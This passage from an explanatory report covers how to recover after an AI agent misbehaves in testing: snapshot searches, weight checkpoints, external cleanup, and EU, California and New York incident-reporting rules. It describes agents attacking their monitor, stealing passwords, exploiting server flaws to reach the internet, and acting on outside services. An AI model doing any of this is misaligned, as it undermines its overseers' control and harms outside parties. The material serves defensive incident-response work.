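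If the agent's change stayed in place, the engineers don't have to search every snapshot to find the first one that contains it. They can check the middle snapshot, discard the half that can't contain the first affected one, and repeat. This takes at most nine checks for the 288 memory snapshots of a three-day test. The search can fail if the agent deleted and recreated its script, and it finds only a change the engineers know to look for.

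The search for a clean snapshot may have to go back months before an attack. Agents first wrote to OpenAI's Artifactory server in April, and they attacked Hugging Face in July. A copy of the server from July 1 would have predated the attack but still contained notes and files from earlier agents.

A clean snapshot still contains the original security flaws, so engineers need to fix the virtual machine software and the pause that failed to trigger before restarting the example system. After OpenAI rebuilt its Artifactory server, agents soon used another flaw in it to get back onto the internet.

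If engineers restore the identity server from Tuesday's snapshot, the passwords they revoked on Wednesday may also start working again, including those the agent stole. The engineers have to revoke these passwords again before reconnecting anything.

### Why a flaw in the weights comes back

The weights didn't change during the test, so every snapshot from that week refers to the same ones. If training gave the model a tendency to attack its monitor, restoring Monday's snapshot removes Wednesday's notes and files but keeps the tendency.

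In the worked causal test, the agent still attacked the monitor in 6 percent of runs after the investigator corrected the prompt. If the laboratory restored the system and ran it 20 more times under those conditions, the chance of at least one further attack would be

1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71 percent.

To remove the tendency, developers have to change the weights, either by training the model further or by returning to an earlier training checkpoint. The checkpoint should come from before the tendency appeared, but that point may be hard to identify because training changes a model gradually. Developers can run the same test on several checkpoints to see where the rate of the behavior rises. An older checkpoint lacks useful abilities the model learned later, and it may still have a weaker form of the tendency.

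Until operators have fixed the weights, it is sensible to run the restored model only under stricter isolation and to assume that it will try again.

### What restoration cannot undo

Restoring a machine does not undo what the agent did elsewhere. Resetting AISI's virtual machines, for example, would not have removed what its agent left on GitHub or warned the users the agent had interacted with. AISI needed GitHub's help to do both, and it contacted other affected parties separately.

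The responders therefore need a list of every outside action the agent took, compiled from logs it couldn't alter. Some actions are easy to remedy by closing an account or withdrawing a software package. But the people who received a message have already read it, and a company that installed the package has to inspect its own systems. If the air gap held in the running example, this list should be very short.

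The laboratory can't shut down or restore a copy of the weights on someone else's hardware. It can revoke the passwords the copy might know, warn the companies whose computers the copy may be using, and ask them to delete it. Even then, the laboratory can't be sure that every copy is gone, because a thief can keep one on a disconnected drive.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The law also affects what a company may change after an incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the authorities. High-risk systems include some used in employment and law enforcement.

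Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* sets out a general reporting deadline of 15 days after the company becomes aware of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* lists deadlines of ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or certain other serious incidents. The company may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

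The provider must then investigate. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* says that during the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect later analysis of the incident. An emergency power cut without notice probably isn't a breach, since its purpose is to stop harm, but retraining the model or wiping its memory files to test a theory could be. The Commission had not yet published its final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared.

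Article 73 applies before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date. In July 2026, the European Union adopted the AI Omnibus, an amending law that left that date unchanged but postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. The postponed rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

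Article 73 therefore formally applies, but the classification it depends on does not yet apply, so the most natural reading is that the article will have little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, it probably wouldn't cover the agent in the running example, because that agent is an unreleased model in a private test.

### General-purpose models, California and New York

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and that the draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover this duty. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

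The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to meet that duty. Signatories send a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself to outside systems. They also analyze the causes, describe the chain of events and keep incident records for at least five years.

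California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on the monitor in the running example might not qualify.

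New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident, so a laboratory covered by both laws should plan around that deadline.

| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Main deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Formally applies, but the high-risk classification does not | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents |
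| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supporting a duty already in force | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |

None of these requires a full state snapshot. A company that had erased the memory of every machine involved could still comply through written reports, logs and an analysis of causes. SB 53 has a five-year retention rule, but it covers the unredacted versions of safety documents that a developer publishes with parts removed.

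The Omnibus comes closest because it lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order could presumably cover an existing snapshot, and a company that ignores it can be fined. But this power applies only to systems the AI Office supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An order issued days after an incident also can't recover memory lost in the first minute.
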